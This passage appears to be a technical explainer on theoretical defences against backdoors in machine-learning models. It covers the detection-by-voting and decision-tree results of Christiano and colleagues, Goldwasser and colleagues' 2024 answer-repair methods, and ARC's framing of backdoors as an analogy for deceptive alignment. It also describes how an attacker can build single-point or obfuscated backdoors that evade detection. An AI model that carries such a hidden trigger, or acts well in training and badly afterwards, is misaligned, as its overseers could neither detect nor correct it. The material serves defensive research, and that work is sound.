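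The defender has a chance only because the trigger x* is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen f. Suppose that every function in F equals 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could pick the function that equals 1 at x*, and let f* equal 1 at some other random point. The backdoor would then change the output at x* from 1 to 0. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function that equals 1 at a single random point and an input on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so they could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

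Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is drawn. The random trigger almost certainly misses the point where f equals 1, so f is 0 at the trigger and f* must be 1 there. The only such function in F is 1 at the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The defender can therefore flag every input on which the supplied function outputs 1. With 20-bit inputs, this causes a false alarm on about one in a million clean inputs.

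Some real attacks come close to meeting the condition that the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker can build a stealth edit around almost any prompt, so a randomly drawn one would usually work. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the one input on which the defence fails.

The condition also makes the result less useful for the problem that motivated it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano's team worked, was concerned with models that behave well in training and badly once they detect that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the trigger in that case would depend on the model's own reasoning instead of chance.

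### Learning from samples that miss the trigger

The defender's best possible performance depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of points that functions in F can label in every possible way. The class of functions that output 1 at exactly one point has VC dimension 1, because no function in it labels two points 1. Functions that divide a plane along a straight line have VC dimension 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any set of four points in all 16.

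Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d, the best possible defence fails with probability of order d·ε, capped at one half, the failure rate of guessing.

A simple attack shows why the defender can't do much better. The attacker takes d points that F can label in every way, and gives all but one of them probability ε each and the last point the rest. The attacker then labels the points at random to get f. If the trigger is one of the rare points, the attacker changes only its label. Every labelling was equally likely, so the defender can't tell the changed one from the original and has to guess. The trigger is a rare point with probability (d − 1)ε, and the guess is wrong half the time.

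The matching defence relies on small random samples, which usually miss every input where the two functions differ:

1. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and records the suspect function's answers.
2. A learning algorithm predicts the answer to the input under suspicion from these examples alone.
3. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.
4. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's own answer, the defender flags the input.

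Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including a point where f and f* differ, so most predictions come from examples that agree entirely with the original function. The proof's learning algorithm errs with probability at most d/m when it has m − 1 examples. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample contains 200,000 inputs and the learner's error is at most 0.5%. With enough votes, the overall failure rate is at most about 1.5%.

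This resembles partition voting, except that the suspect model labels the training data. Again, only the probability of the trigger region matters, not its shape or radius. Unlike in trigger inversion, a less likely trigger is easier to detect, because the samples can be larger without including a point from the trigger region.

Instead of retraining, the defender can average the outputs of functions in F that are close to the suspect one. This gives nearly the same guarantee, with an extra logarithmic factor.

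### When computing time is limited

The learning algorithm in the main proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that the defender can replace it with any efficient learner for the class F. F is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a close approximation to any function in F from random examples. Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

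No efficient defence against single-point backdoors exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that two programs with the same behaviour cannot be told apart efficiently. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's output at exactly one input, and no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger and the full circuit. The signature backdoor is easier to detect, because anyone who has both the weights and a triggered input can run the signature check.

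ARC notes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit. The trigger would also be easy to detect with the secret key the attacker used to build the original function. Records of how a model was made may therefore help defenders when the finished weights don't.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth d receives a fraction 2^(−d) of them. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and a leaf at depth k in the backdoored one. The two trees give different answers on every input that reaches both leaves, and such inputs make up at least 2^(−(j+k)) of the total. The trees can disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so at least one of the two leaves must be deep.

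A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in a tree of limited size. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and an ε of 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, j + k is at least 40. The defender flags every input that reaches depth 20 or more, which includes at most 0.1% of clean inputs. The defender misses the trigger only if k is below 20. In that case j is at least 21, which has a probability of at most 0.05% for a random trigger. The check evaluates the tree once and requires no learning.

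A comparable check for neural networks might flag inputs that activate a rarely active neuron, but it would share the weaknesses of pruning inactive neurons. Christiano and colleagues show how an attacker could hide the unusual activity, using two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input. Every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the rare case. The researchers leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, a class that is hard to learn under a standard assumption.

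### Repairing an answer without looking for a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) ignore the model's answer at the input x* and calculate a replacement from its answers at other inputs, without trying to detect a backdoor or recognise a trigger. The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. If a program adds correctly on most inputs, a user can split a sum into randomly chosen sums, combine the results, and repeat until most of the answers agree.

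Suppose that the true function is linear, such as a price that rises in proportion to each of several quantities. Along any straight line through x*, its values also form a straight line, so two of them determine all the others. The repair works as follows:

1. The defender draws a random point x and then a second point x′ on the line from x* through x.
2. The model f answers at both points.
3. The defender extends the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
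4. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results.

If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate is

y = (r′·f(x) − r·f(x′))/(r′ − r).

If the model answers 18 at distance 4 from x* and 22 at distance 6, the estimate at x* is 10. The estimate is the same even if the backdoored model would answer 500 at x*, or at every point nearby. This avoids the objection to smoothing, which is that its queries all lie close to a point the attacker chose.

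The defender must draw x′ so that x and x′, taken separately, are each uniformly distributed over the whole input region, because the model's average accuracy then applies to both. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, both answers are good at least 90% of the time, and taking the median filters out the rest. Choosing x′ uniformly along the line would put it near x* too often. In a ball centred on x*, half of such points would lie within half the radius, where a high-dimensional ball has almost none of its volume. The defender must therefore strongly favour points far from x* when drawing x′.

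This amplifies the model's errors, because x and x′ tend to be far from x* and close to each other. In the example, if the answers are 18.1 and 21.9, the estimate moves from 10 to 10.5, so errors of 0.1 grow to 0.5. In n dimensions, the growth is proportional to n. The theorem guarantees a final error of at most δ if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and a δ of 0.1, the guarantee requires accuracy to within 0.0000016. The attacker can still steer the answer anywhere within the final margin of error. A refined version prevents systematic steering and reduces the growth to about n^0.9, assuming the noise in the true labels is harmless and independent of the input.

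The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the basic version needs no labelled data, whereas fitting a new linear function takes at least about n examples. For polynomials of degree k, the defender uses k + 1 points on the line, but errors can grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. With n = 3,072 and k = 2, (nk²)^k is about 150 million.

A third method replaces the whole model. It applies when inputs are strings of +1s and −1s and the true function is close to a sum of a few products of input values, each with a sizeable coefficient. Shallow decision trees are one example. The defender queries the suspect model to find which products matter, then estimates their coefficients from clean labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model yields the same list of products, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

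All three methods assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with random labelled examples. Their security depends on what the defender knows about the true function and the distribution of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. If the true function has no structure, its value at one point can't be used to predict its value at another, and repairing the model is no easier than learning the function from scratch.

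### How far the two defences are from a large network

The table compares detection by voting with the basic repair for linear functions.

| | Detection by voting, Christiano and colleagues | Linear repair, Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| Distribution of inputs | Any, even one the attacker chooses | Uniform over a known convex region |
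| True function | In a known class, with ε far below 1/d | Close to linear |
| Access to the model | Full description and random inputs | Queries only |
| Result | A warning about one input | A replacement answer |

The main obstacle to detection by voting is scale. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a dimension of 8 billion, the proof's formula requires an ε of about 8 in 100 trillion to limit the failure rate to 1%. The defender would have to train each voting model on about 2.4 trillion answers from the suspect model, and the proof uses up to a few thousand votes. Real learning often needs far less data than the theory requires, so a version that uses less data may work in practice, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

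The defender also can't easily confirm that ε is so small. The upper bounds that Sutton's team calculated on the chance of a stealth edit activating by accident are billions of times too high.

Linear repair needs little computation, but large networks don't meet its assumptions. A uniformly random image is noise, and there is no reason to expect an image classifier to be accurate on it. Even with random real photographs, the defender would need a rule for working out one photograph's label from the labels of others, and the 2024 work gives such a rule only for its linear, polynomial and Fourier cases.
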